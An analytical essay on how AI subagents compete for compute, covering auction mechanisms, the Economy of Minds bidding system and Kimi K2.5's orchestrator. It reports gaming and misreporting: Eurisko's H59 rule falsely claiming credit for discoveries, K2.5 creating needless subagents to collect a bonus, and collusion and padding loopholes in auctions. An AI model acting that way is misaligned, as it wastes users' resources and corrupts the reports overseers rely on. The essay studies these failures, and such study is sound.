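Payments can remove the conflict, but an ordinary market doesn't. Ghodsi and colleagues considered giving users A and B half the cluster each and letting them trade at market prices. B would get about 55% of the processors, enough for 1.64 tasks. If B falsely claimed to need 2 GB of memory per task instead of 1, the claim would change the prices, and B would get 60% of the processors, enough for 1.8 tasks.

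A *second-price auction* avoids this by charging the winner the runner-up's bid. Say one block of compute is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 40 and gains 20. If B bids 70 instead, it wins but pays 60 for something worth 40 to it, and loses 20. A bid of 50 would change nothing for B, because A would still win. Bidders can safely reveal their values because their own bids never set the price they pay, whereas Niskanen's legislature loses by revealing its demand.

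The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, or VCG, extends this to many units and many kinds of resource. Everyone reports what each possible allocation is worth to them, and the system picks the allocation with the highest total value. Each unit then pays for the work it displaces. As *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) sets out, the charge to unit $m$ is

$$t_m = \max_x \sum_{i \neq m} u_i(x) - \sum_{i \neq m} u_i(x^*),$$

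where $u_i(x)$ is the value that unit $i$ reports for allocation $x$, and $x^*$ is the chosen allocation. The first sum is what the others could have had without unit $m$, and the second is what they actually get. If there are two blocks and three units that want one each, worth 60, 40 and 30, the top two win and each pays 30, because each displaces the third.

The system collects more than it pays out. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the surplus is destroyed if no seller receives it, and uses a language model to search for formulas that return some of it. A unit's refund can't depend on its own bid, because the unit would then have a reason to lie again. An orchestrator that issues the credits itself can simply take back the surplus.

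*Tycoon*, a 2004 paper proposing a computing market, simulated 100 users who attached weights to their tasks. When weights were free, strategic users gave every task the highest weight, and the total value produced fell to zero once demand saturated the system. When users had to pay for weights from a fixed income, the system still produced a lot of value under heavy load.

### What changes when the claimant is a subagent

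The subagent that bids 70 for a block worth 40 ends up 20 credits poorer. If the subagent stops existing when its task ends and nobody counts the credits, it loses nothing by bidding high, as in *Tycoon* without a market. The charge matters only if the developer subtracts it from the score used in training or selection, or if a long-lived agent needs the credits later.

A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to lie but can't correct a badly chosen objective, because an honest bid shows only what the block is worth for the subagent's local objective. A search subagent whose grader rewards long lists of sources might honestly bid 70 for a block that adds only 40 to the final answer. The auction would give it the block and charge it the correct price.

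Dominant resource fairness doesn't need credits, but it assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions, which fits subagents less well. A search subagent might use one tool call and 5,000 tokens for each source, but it could also think longer about fewer sources, which changes the proportion. And if tokens are the only scarce resource, the rule reduces to max-min fairness, so a subagent with important work gets no more than one with trivial work.

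Creating duplicate claimants defeats both rules. Suppose A, in the cluster with 9 processors, registers as two users with identical tasks. In the formula, the sums become 2 for processors and 13/6 for memory, and the common share falls from 2/3 to 6/13. But A now collects that share twice, so it runs about 4.15 tasks instead of 3, while B drops from 2 to about 1.38. A subagent allowed to start helpers could do this without misstating what any task needs.

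VCG charges have a similar loophole. Suppose a pair of blocks is worth 60 to a coding subagent, which needs both, and 50 to a search subagent. With honest bids, the coding subagent wins and pays 50. If the search subagent instead sends two helpers that each bid 61 for one block, both win. Neither helper pays anything, because the other's bid alone would still have beaten the coding subagent's. The system gets work worth 50 instead of 60 and collects no charge.

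Two independent subagents, each valuing one block at 25, could get the same result by agreeing to bid 61. Dominant resource fairness resists such collusion better, since a group can't lie in a way that benefits every member. But it doesn't stop a subagent with no work of its own from claiming a share and passing it on.

The natural defense against duplicates is to count all of a subagent's helpers as part of one claim. Cluster software does this for departments and their teams, but Stoica and Ghodsi report that Hadoop's versions of the rule could leave resources idle or starve users when they followed such a hierarchy. In one of their examples, a department entitled to half of at least one resource gets only a third of each, because its two teams need different resources.

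### Language models as bidders

The proofs assume that bidders act on their incentives, but language models don't always. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put language-model agents in a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that whether they bid truthfully depended on the model. Truthful bidding was the best choice for all of them, so the untruthful bids were not a rational attempt to gain. An orchestrator that uses several models might therefore give a block to the one that bids most carelessly. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly stopped exaggerating once it no longer benefited them, but they could look up what they would gain from each possible report.

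*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. VCG requires each bidder to have one fixed set of values, but a language model's preferences can change with its prompt. The paper proves that for any payment scheme, there is some assignment of prompts under which honest reporting is strictly worse than lying. The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary prompts have this effect. If the orchestrator writes a subagent's instructions once, and they fix the subagent's values for the whole auction, the classical guarantee still applies to those values.

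*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses a second-price auction at each step of a job to allocate the right to act, rather than to divide compute. It builds on a 2020 result by Chang and colleagues that assumes agents care only about the immediate transaction. An agent that looked ahead might overbid now to keep a rival from earning credits to use later.

The 2020 result also assumes that every agent has an exact clone in the market. The clone bids the same amount, so the winner pays the full value of the opportunity, and the payment goes to the agent whose work created that opportunity. Without clones, an opportunity worth 60 to the best agent and 40 to the next sells for 40, and the agent that created it is underpaid by 20. The designer of a system made of different models therefore has to choose between underpaying earlier agents and adding duplicates, which must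 then bid independently.

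## Economy of Minds: agents that bid for the right to act

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the right to act. Agents that earn money stay in the system and those that run out disappear, so the auction also selects among them. The system has two predecessors, and the older one shows how easily this kind of selection can go wrong.

### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

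Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko, a program that invented concepts and rules of thumb for inventing more. Every concept and rule had a score called Worth, between 0 and 1000. Other things being equal, the program chose rules with higher Worth to run. The score was supposed to reflect results. When Eurisko designed fleets for a space-war game, for example, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because simulated ships that carried them kept losing.

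Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), recalls that H59, one of the first rules EURISKO invented, soon had a Worth of nearly 999. He could not see why, so he watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a slightly different version, in which the rule looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and entered its name as their creator. Johnson adds that the rule did nothing useful.

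The trick was hard to stop because Eurisko's rules could modify all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules could not change it.

Eurisko generated many rules and raised the Worth of those with good records, so a rule that happened to falsify its record would gain Worth. H59 therefore didn't need to learn anything, although Johnson comments that it had in effect learned to cheat. H59 is a clear early case of reward hacking but weaker evidence of resource-seeking, because neither account reports how much extra running time it gained from its score.

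### Rules that pay one another

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum tried a different way of giving credit. His program, the Hayek machine, is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect. The program consisted of many simple rules, each with a condition and an action, that competed for the right to act and paid one another. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum tested it on simulated block-stacking puzzles, where it learned to solve harder problems than any earlier learning program had.

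Qi and colleagues credit Baum with introducing property rights into this kind of system. A rule that wins a turn in effect owns the situation it creates, because the next rule has to pay it for the right to act. Each payment between rules comes out of some rule's balance. H59 could increase its own credit without reducing any other rule's, but in a system with payments, a rule can't gain money by signing its name to finished work. This protection fails if rules can edit the record of who owns what, which is the same problem Lenat had.

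According to Qi and colleagues, Baum found that rules that could adjust their bids sometimes produced speculative bubbles. A rule can profit by paying 20 for a turn if the next rule will pay 25, even though the finished task will earn only 10. A later rule eventually takes the loss, but by then the earlier rules have profited.

### How an agent gets a turn

Economy of Minds replaces Baum's simple rules with language-model agents. They all run on the same model, whose parameters never change, and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has two prompts. The *trigger* is for deciding whether the agent should wake up, given the current state of the work, and the other contains instructions for what to do if the agent wins a turn. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of credits.

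At every step, the agents that have woken up enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its own bid, not the runner-up's as in a second-price auction, to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act has no predecessor, so it pays "the house," which is the system itself. The agent that acts last receives the reward for the finished task. John Holland proposed this chain of payments, known as a *bucket brigade*, in 1985.

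If $b_t$ is the bid of the agent that acts at step $t$, $b_{t+1}$ is the next winner's bid, and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at step $t$, the agent's gain is

$$r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t.$$

Suppose the minimum-wage question goes to three such agents, with no orchestrator. A search agent wakes when there are no studies yet, a coding agent wakes when there are data to analyze, and a writing agent wakes when the analysis is ready. They bid 3, 5 and 6, respectively, and a correct report earns 10.

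| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 to the house | 5 from the coding agent | 2 |
| Coding | 5 to the search agent | 6 from the writing agent | 1 |
| Writing | 6 to the coding agent | 10 as the reward | 4 |

The three gains add up to 7, the reward minus the 3 that went to the house. The search agent earned money because it created a situation in which another agent would pay to act, so no manager had to judge how much the search contributed.

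Between tasks, the system charges every agent a periodic rent, so an agent that never acts slowly loses its money. It removes agents that have gone bankrupt. It then creates new ones by either copying the richest agent and making a small change to the copy's prompt, or taking a bankrupt or very poor agent and rewriting its prompt to correct whatever went wrong.

The first time a new agent wakes, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest bid among the other agents awake at that step. A new writing agent might therefore enter at 6.1. This guarantees that it wins once, which tests what it can do. Its bid then stays fixed, so it keeps outbidding the old writing agent whenever both are awake. The old agent may end up paying rent without earning anything, even if the newcomer is no better at writing.

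### Who profits when the work is worthless

Now suppose that every report fails and earns nothing. On the first task, the writing agent loses 6, but the search agent still gains 2 and the coding agent gains 1, because they are paid before anybody knows the result.

The losses then move backward along the chain. In the published training procedure, a bankruptcy cancels the current attempt. The system removes the bankrupt agent, restores the other agents' balances to what they were at the start of the task, and runs the task again without it. If each agent starts with 10 credits, and there is no rent and there are no replacements, the balances change as follows:

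| | Search | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one failed task | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| After two | 14 | 6 | bankrupt |
| After three | 16 | 1 | |
| After four | 13 | bankrupt | |

The writing agent goes bankrupt on the second task. When the system reruns that task, no other agent buys the coding agent's work, and the coding agent loses 5. The search agent keeps making money until the coding agent is gone too, then loses 3 on every task and goes bankrupt on the ninth.

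The mechanism eventually removes all three agents, but for several tasks in a row the search agent has more money than it started with, even though its work produces nothing useful. If the system copies its richest agent during that time, it will copy the search agent. Replacing the removed agents could prolong the problem, because each new agent brings starting money and can spend some of it on the same worthless analysis.

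### Padding loses money slowly

A do-nothing agent that tried to earn money in this chain would lose money. Suppose it wakes after the coding agent has finished. The writing agent is also awake, with a bid of 6, so the do-nothing agent has to bid more than 6 to get a turn. If it bids 6.5, it pays 6.5 to the coding agent and changes nothing. The writing agent then takes the next turn and pays the do-nothing agent 6, leaving it with a loss of 0.5. The coding agent gains 1.5 instead of 1, and the writing agent still gains 4.

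The same thing happens elsewhere in the chain. An idle agent must outbid whichever agent would have acted anyway, and that agent later pays the idle one only its own, lower bid. This is a safeguard against padding that Niskanen's legislature lacked.

However, the loss is only the difference between the two bids. A newcomer that does nothing and enters with a premium of 0.1 loses 0.1 each time. Ignoring rent, if it started with 10 credits, it could waste about a hundred turns before going bankrupt. An agent that wins several turns in a row pays its bid to itself after the first turn, so the later turns are free. Two idle agents with equal bids can also pass the turn back and forth, wasting ten turns for the price of one because their payments to each other cancel out.

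In one run of a programming task, agents that edit code took six consecutive turns, and in another run, agents that submit the finished program did the same. Those turns may have been useful, but if a single agent took all six in either run, it paid for only one of them.

The argument against padding also assumes that another agent acts afterward. The last agent collects the whole reward, so an agent can profit by stepping in at the end. If the writing agent leaves a finished report for another agent to submit, an agent that only submits it can pay 7, collect 10 and keep 3. New agents should then bid more and more for the right to submit, which sends most of the money back to the agents that did the work, but this takes time. In the scientific research experiment, the family of agents that gave final answers grew during training. Qi and colleagues attribute this to writing the answer becoming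 more valuable as the earlier reasoning improved, but being next to the reward may also have helped.

### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues mostly compared groups of deliberately limited agents with single agents that could do the whole job. The limited agents might have only one tool, one role or room for a short answer. The five tasks were:

- **MATH**, a set of competition problems. The group had planners, executors and verifiers, each restricted to between 64 and 256 tokens of output.
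- **Finance-Agent-Bench**, which asks questions about company filings. Each agent could use only one tool.
- **FrontierScience-Research**, a set of open-ended scientific problems.
- **Accelerator design**, in which agents look for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network on a chip. The score multiplies energy use by running time.
- **Cloudcast**, in which agents improve a program that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible.

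The baselines were ReAct, a single agent with access to every tool; GEA, whose agents improve by sharing experience; a debate among several agents; OpenEvolve, which evolves a program with one coding agent; and DOSA, a chip-design method that does not use language models. For Cloudcast, the baselines also included a group that made repeated attempts without selection.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Baselines |
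|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B (% correct) | 57.0 best, 43.9 mean | 51.9 for a single agent |
| Finance-Agent-Bench (% correct) | 60.0 in the main test | 45.0 for ReAct, 50.0 for GEA, 50.0 for debate |
| FrontierScience-Research (% correct) | 20.0 best, 8.5 mean | 5.0 best and 1.8 mean for GEA |
| Accelerator design (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for ReAct, 80.2 for DOSA |
| Cloudcast cost (lower is better) | 657 best, 673 mean | 930 for OpenEvolve, 999 for repeated attempts |

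The MATH result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Qi and colleagues report that training raised the group's accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the 51.9% of a single agent using the same model. But their ablation table, which shows the effects of changing parts of the system, lists 57.0% as the best run and 43.9% as the mean, which is below the single agent's score. That score is also an officially reported figure, not the result of a matching run. With a second model, Gemma 2 9B, the group rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, only slightly above the single agent's 44.3%.

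The finance and science tests each had only 20 questions, so a score of 60% on the finance test means 12 correct answers, compared with 9 or 10 for the baselines. In the ablations, the full system averaged 52.5% on the same test. The Cloudcast result is more convincing, because even the average of three attempts was far better than both baselines. The project page for *Economy of Minds* lists 673 as the average and 657 as the best, which clarifies a passage in the paper where 673 is listed as the best.

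These results do not show that a market uses computing power more efficiently than a single agent. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports that the groups had 10 to 17 agents and that comparisons with equal computing budgets are still planned. Such comparisons are needed because an episode and an iteration can use different amounts of computing power. On Cloudcast, Economy of Minds had 30 episodes and OpenEvolve had 300 iterations, but the episodes that Qi and colleagues describe contained 4 to 22 turns, and every living agent also ran its trigger at every step.

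### Selection did more than the auction

The ablations on the finance task help to separate the parts of the system:

| Version | Mean (% correct) | Best (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without the auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Without repairing failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. Removing either of the two ways of creating new agents lowered it much more, to below the single agent's 45%. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from changing the agents' prompts and much less from bidding for turns.

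On MATH, Qi and colleagues changed the amounts of money instead. Multiplying rent by ten lowered the mean from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. The larger rewards may have lowered the mean by keeping weak agents solvent, much as a generous grant lets a bureau put off a reorganization. But the differences are small, and the best run's score fell by at least ten points under every change, so luck could explain part of the differences.

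### What the proofs cover

An appendix to the paper asks whether competition drives bids toward what a turn is really worth to the agent that wins it. Consider a situation that keeps recurring. Let $V^*$ be the highest average payoff that any eligible agent could get from acting there, counting both the reward and the next agent's payment. Let $\beta$ be the highest bid that survives in the long run, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ the largest premium a newcomer can receive. Then

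$$V^* - \varepsilon_{\max} \le \beta \le V^*.$$

The upper limit holds because an agent that bids more than its average payoff loses money and eventually goes bankrupt. The lower limit depends on newcomers. As long as bids are well below the value of a turn, a good newcomer can bid higher and still profit, and sooner or later one will survive.

In the three-agent example, suppose the largest premium is 0.5. The writing agent's turn is worth 10, so the surviving bid for it ends up between 9.5 and 10. That makes the coding agent's turn worth at least 9.5, so its bid reaches at least 9. By the same reasoning, the search agent's bid reaches at least 8.5. The house now collects at least 8.5 of the 10 credits, and the three agents together keep at most 1.5, down from 7. Competition has taken away most of their surplus, as Niskanen hoped it would with bureaus.

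The proof assumes that payoffs follow a stable pattern and that there is always some chance of a near-ideal newcomer appearing. It also describes the long run, whereas the training runs for MATH, finance, science and Cloudcast lasted between 30 and 100 tasks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that bids match values only coarsely, partly because each agent has a single bid for all the situations in which it acts.

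Two further theorems concern the quality of the work. One shows that if every auction winner is nearly the best eligible agent, the whole chain is nearly as good as possible, though the small losses at each step add up. The other shows that if bids are close to true values, the auction does almost as well as a coordinator that always knows which agent to choose. These results explain why accurate bids would be useful, but they assume near-best winners or accurate bids, and a designer would want to know whether those conditions hold.

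The appendix also proves that "malicious" agents disappear, where a malicious agent is defined as one whose bid is always higher than its average payoff by some margin. An agent that profits by deceiving the grader is not malicious by this definition, so the proof does not apply to it.

Groups of colluding agents are harder to eliminate because the money they pay one another stays in the group. The theorem guarantees their removal only if every part of the group that could survive would lose money to outsiders. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a group could persist if it breaks even or profits, and that it might form a monopoly.

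### Growth without a wish to grow

Wealth in this system lets an agent survive and produce offspring. The agent can't use it to buy tokens directly or to raise its bid. But an agent that survives gets more chances to act, and its copies also compete for turns, so a successful line of agents can take over much of the work.

In the finance experiment, the families of agents that searched company filings and the web each grew to between five and eight members. In the scientific research run, nine of the eleven successful episodes relied on descendants of one executor. These families grew because the system copied rich agents. This is the route by selection described in the first section, and it doesn't require any agent to want anything. According to the paper's formal description, an agent decides whether to wake based on its prompt and the current state of the task, neither of which includes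 its balance. From outside, though, such a family resembles a bureau that has expanded its staff.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with access to every tool would take over the finance task. The generalist briefly multiplied, then shrank to a single copy while the specialists kept growing. The researchers attribute its decline to its prompt, which filled up with general warnings while the specialists' prompts became more exact. This result is reassuring about broad tool access as a route to monopoly. But the generalist had no stronger tendency to seek credits than the specialists did, so its failure is weak evidence of how the system would treat a resource-seeking agent.

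A job can be short even when many agents are available. One protein-purification problem took only three turns with 14 agents available, and the answer received full marks. By then, the executor had acquired a prompt that told it to check its own work, so the verifiers did not activate. But if all 14 agents ran their triggers at each turn, the system still made 42 trigger checks to choose three actions, and no agent paid for them.

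Some evidence suggests that the system learned to use resource-intensive actions more carefully. In Cloudcast, early evaluation agents repeatedly called the official scorer when the program had not improved. The system then rewrote the evaluator's prompt to require checks that use fewer resources first, and later to require an estimate of whether the score would change. Similar checks appeared in the prompts of agents that built and submitted the program. These changes reduce overuse, but they don't show that the market by itself rewards agents for using fewer resources, because a language model wrote them in response to particular failures.

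It couldn't do so reliably, because the agents do not pay for tokens. A coding agent pays 5 for its turn whether it writes 50 tokens or 250. An agent that reads one file pays the same rent as an agent that reads a hundred. If longer work raises the reward even slightly, selection favors longer work, whatever it costs the user.

The reward itself matters even more, because the market passes on an error in the grader to every agent in the chain. Suppose the grader gives 10 for a report with ten relevant studies and 12 for one with fifty, although the extra forty add nothing. Once bids have caught up with these rewards, agents will pay nearly 10 to write a report from ten studies and nearly 12 to write one from fifty. A search agent can then buy a turn for 10.1, add forty useless studies and sell the result for 11.9. It makes a profit and has offspring, unlike the do-nothing agent, which lost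 money because its turn left the reward unchanged.

The experiments do not show how the agents would behave if they could choose their own bids. John's article describes agents that estimate how suitable they are and bid accordingly, but in the released system the agent only decides whether to wake, and a rule sets the bid. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, one bid shared by all agents, and bids proportional to wealth. They report that the fixed rule worked best but give no figures for the alternatives. Bids proportional to wealth would be the most interesting for a study of resource-seeking, since a rich agent could outbid others for turns and use those turns to earn more money.

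The same system could test how much overuse selection alone produces. An experimenter could train two populations on the same tasks with the same grader, but charge agents for each token in only one population. The charge would come out of an agent's balance, so it would affect which agents survive without any prompt mentioning cost. If the uncharged population came to use far more tokens for equally good answers, selection would have produced the waste, and a price would have been enough to prevent it.

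## Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator that created needless subagents

In Economy of Minds, agents multiplied because the system copied the richest ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead rewarded an orchestrator directly for creating subagents, then had to keep it from creating useless ones. The resulting model, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 steps. A step is roughly one use of a tool.

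### Two temporary bonuses

Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts becomes more likely. According to the model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), only the orchestrator learned, while the subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The developers kept the subagents fixed to avoid dividing credit among them, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did well.

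The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the system did the whole task. The second is a bonus for creating subagents, and the third is a bonus for subtasks they finish. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the bonuses.

The developers added the creation bonus to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself although subagents are available. Suppose that early in training, an orchestrator answers 60% of questions like the minimum-wage one correctly when it works alone, but only 50% when it divides the work among four subagents, because it is still bad at dividing work. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the orchestrator learns to work alone and never gets the practice that would make delegation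 worthwhile. A bonus of 0.05 for each subagent raises the average reward for delegating from 0.50 to 0.70, compared with 0.60 for working alone.

But the same bonus would pay even more for a pretense. The orchestrator could start ten subagents with nothing useful to do, answer the question itself and collect 1.10. The Kimi Team calls this *spurious parallelism* and classes it as reward hacking: the orchestrator creates many subagents without a meaningful division of the work. In the terms used here, it is padding. (The numbers are invented, since Moonshot AI has not published the size of its bonuses.)

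The finish bonus was meant to stop this. It discourages an orchestrator from assigning vague or impossible subtasks, because subagents fail to finish them, but it probably works less well against trivial ones. A trivial subtask, such as proofreading one sentence, is easier to finish than a useful one, so an orchestrator could give its subagents trivial work and collect both bonuses.

The developers' stronger safeguard was to gradually reduce both weights to zero. By the end of training, an idle subagent neither raised nor lowered the orchestrator's reward in this formula, so the reward did little to remove a habit of creating idle subagents if the answers were just as good.

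In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train groups of agents, Zhang (2026) treats this schedule as the clearest acknowledgment in the surveyed work that such bonuses help early but do harm later. Nobody has a theory of when to withdraw them. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if developers withdraw them too soon, but has more time to learn padding if they wait too long.

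### No count of the needless subagents

Moonshot AI's accounts of the swarm include no figures on how often either failure occurred. Moonshot AI calls serial collapse "a common failure mode" in its launch post, and the Kimi Team describes spurious parallelism without giving an example. The accounts also lack a comparison with an orchestrator trained without the finish bonus, which would show how much spurious parallelism the bonus prevented.

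A chart in the technical report shows that accuracy and the average number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training. That pattern could come from better delegation alone or from a mixture of better delegation and needless subagents.

One published run shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. A user asked K2.5 to analyze 24 hours of video-game recordings in 32 files and build a web page about them. The orchestrator created one subagent for each file, which is a real division of a large job. It later created nine more to cut short clips from the videos. It gave one of these subagents the exact command to run, so it could apparently have run the commands itself. The clips were separate pieces of work, and cutting them at the same time may have been faster, so this isn't clearly spurious parallelism. But each of the nine subagents had to read its instructions and write a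 report about a job that took a single command.

*SwarmBench* provides weak outside evidence of padding. Of the ten models it tested as orchestrators, K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. *SwarmBench* attributes this to some orchestrators leaving subagents waiting or having them repeat work. The evidence is weak because the benchmark did not let orchestrators do the tasks themselves, so it can't show whether K2.5 would have created subagents when it didn't need them.

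### What K2.6 changed

In April 2026 Moonshot AI released a successor that can direct 300 subagents through 4,000 steps. The company reports in its announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, that the coordinator can also detect when an agent stalls and give its task to another. The swarm's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 78.4% to 86.3%.

The announcement doesn't mention either failure or any change to the reward. A help page, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, names the same training method and still lists both problems, calling the second "fake parallelism." *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. The newer help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, repeats the account of the failures and their solution. The company has tripled the number of subagents an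 orchestrator can create but has not published evidence on how many of them are useful.

### A measure that charges for delay

Moonshot AI also limited how long the system could work, both in training and in testing. It did this with a measure called *critical steps*, which counts the steps on the slowest path through the job. The job is divided into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. If the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps in stage $t$, and subagent $i$ takes $s_{i,t}$, the count for the whole job is

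$$\sum_t \left(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\right).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which take 8, 6 and 5 steps. The count is 9, because only the longest branch matters, although the agents take 20 steps in total. The table shows how both numbers change if the orchestrator organizes the work differently.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all the work in sequence | 20 | 20 |
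| Three branches of 8, 6 and 5 steps | 9 | 20 |
| Three branches of 7, 6 and 6 steps | 8 | 20 |
| Branches of 8, 6 and 5, plus three idle helpers that take 4 steps each | 9 | 32 |
| Branches of 8, 6 and 5, plus 97 idle helpers that take 8 steps each | 9 | 796 |

The measure rewards an orchestrator for dividing work evenly, since moving one step from the longest branch to the shortest reduces the count to 8. The Kimi Team is right that excessive subtasks bring little benefit under it, because idle helpers earn no reward. But the measure doesn't count the compute those helpers use, so they add no penalty unless one of them takes longer than the slowest useful branch.

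This way of counting steps can even favor delegating work that gains little from being delegated. If an orchestrator runs nine commands one after another, they count as nine steps. If it instead uses one step to start nine subagents that each take two steps, the count is only three, although the agents take 19 steps in total.

This tradeoff may suit a user who is waiting for an answer, but perhaps not one who pays for tokens. According to Moonshot AI's help page for K2.6, swarm tasks use much more of a subscriber's quota than ordinary agent tasks.

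The step limits in Moonshot AI's tests gave the orchestrator another reason to add subagents. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps itself, but each subagent could take up to 100. An orchestrator that needed 300 searches could get them by creating three subagents. A bureau would have a similar incentive if the legislature granted it a fixed sum for each employee, because it could get more money only by hiring.

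The limits also make it hard to tell how much of K2.5's success came from good organization. In Kimi Team's tests, a single agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp and the swarm scored 78.4%. A single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts into a table, the swarm scored 79.0% to the single agent's 72.7% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons don't equalize total compute between the swarm and the single agent.

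Zhang proposes measuring the share of subagents' actions that are relevant to the task, which would expose idle helpers. If three useful branches take 19 steps in total and three idle helpers take four steps each, 19 of the 31 subagent steps are relevant, or 61%. Someone has to judge which steps are relevant, which is much harder than counting them. An experimenter could avoid that judgment by rerunning a job with a lower limit on subagents and checking whether the answer gets worse.

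### Parkinson's officials

The orchestrator, which held the budget, created more subagents than it needed. It controlled the tools for creating them, while the subagents asked for nothing and had no training that could have taught them to seek resources. Niskanen's model would have led one to suspect the subagents instead.

From the user's point of view, though, the orchestrator resembles a bureau chief who hires too many people. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson satirized such officials in a 1955 essay in The Economist. In his example, an official who feels overworked asks for two subordinates because sharing the work with a colleague would create a rival. The subordinates become overworked too and get two subordinates each. Seven people now do what one did before, and all are busy because they make work for one another.

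Parkinson's best-known evidence came from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of its largest warships in service fell from 62 to 20, while the number of officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, rose from 2,000 to 3,569. New technology may have made the remaining ships harder to administer, so these figures don't prove that the officials were useless.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* compares a self-organizing network of agents to a company, a laboratory or an intelligence agency. Parkinson's essay describes a problem that can occur in any of them. Like Kimi's orchestrator, a superior creates subordinates without enough work to justify them, and their reports then give the superior more to read.

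Like Parkinson's official, K2.5's orchestrator added unneeded subordinates, but for a different reason. The official wants to avoid a rival and enjoys having a staff. The orchestrator had no rival, and it created subagents because its developers rewarded it for doing so. The developers could remove that reward more easily than anyone could remove an official's pride. K2.5's subagents also couldn't multiply in the way Parkinson described, because they couldn't create subagents of their own.

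K2.5 is a clearer example of rewarded growth than most government agencies. Johnson and Libecap found almost no link between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries, whereas Moonshot AI rewarded the orchestrator for creating subagents. That reward makes the needless subagents easy to explain, but it also means the case is weak evidence of what an orchestrator would do without such a reward.

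### Other rewards that invite waste

The creation bonus is one of several rewards that can lead agents to waste resources. Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking in groups of language-model agents:

| Failure | What the agents do | Reward that invites it | Evidence in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The orchestrator creates subagents that do no useful work | A bonus for working in parallel | Moonshot AI's description, without a rate |
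| Free-riding | One subagent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit | One reward shared by the whole team | A known problem in older multi-agent systems, which newer training methods try to correct |
| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages than they need | A score for each message | Observed in systems where agents debate, without a rate |
| Needless tool calls | Agents call tools again and again to no purpose | A reward for each successful call | Two training methods designed to avoid it, without a rate |
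| Verifier collusion | A model and the similar model that grades it drift together | A grade from another language model | Tests of graders that can reveal the drift |

Zhang writes that other researchers have directly measured at least two of these failures but doesn't say which ones, so the whole list can't be treated as measured.

Pseudo-parallelism, communication padding and needless tool calls increase resource use. Suppose a developer rewards a search subagent with 1 point for a correct report and 0.01 points for every search that returns a result. Two hundred pointless searches would then earn 2 points, twice the reward for a correct report. In response to this problem, some developers have made the reward for tool calls depend on the final outcome. This removes the reward for pointless searches that lead to a wrong answer, but it doesn't by itself penalize unnecessary searches.

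Free-riding can instead lead an agent to do too little. If four subagents share a reward and three of them find the answer, training reinforces whatever the fourth did, even if it did nothing. A developer can correct this by estimating how much each subagent added, for example by comparing results with and without it. If the team succeeds 80% of the time either way, the fourth subagent has earned no credit. The same comparison would identify an idle subagent that an orchestrator created to earn a bonus.

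K2.5's design avoids free-riding because its subagents don't learn from the team's reward. But this training also can't teach them to use fewer tokens.

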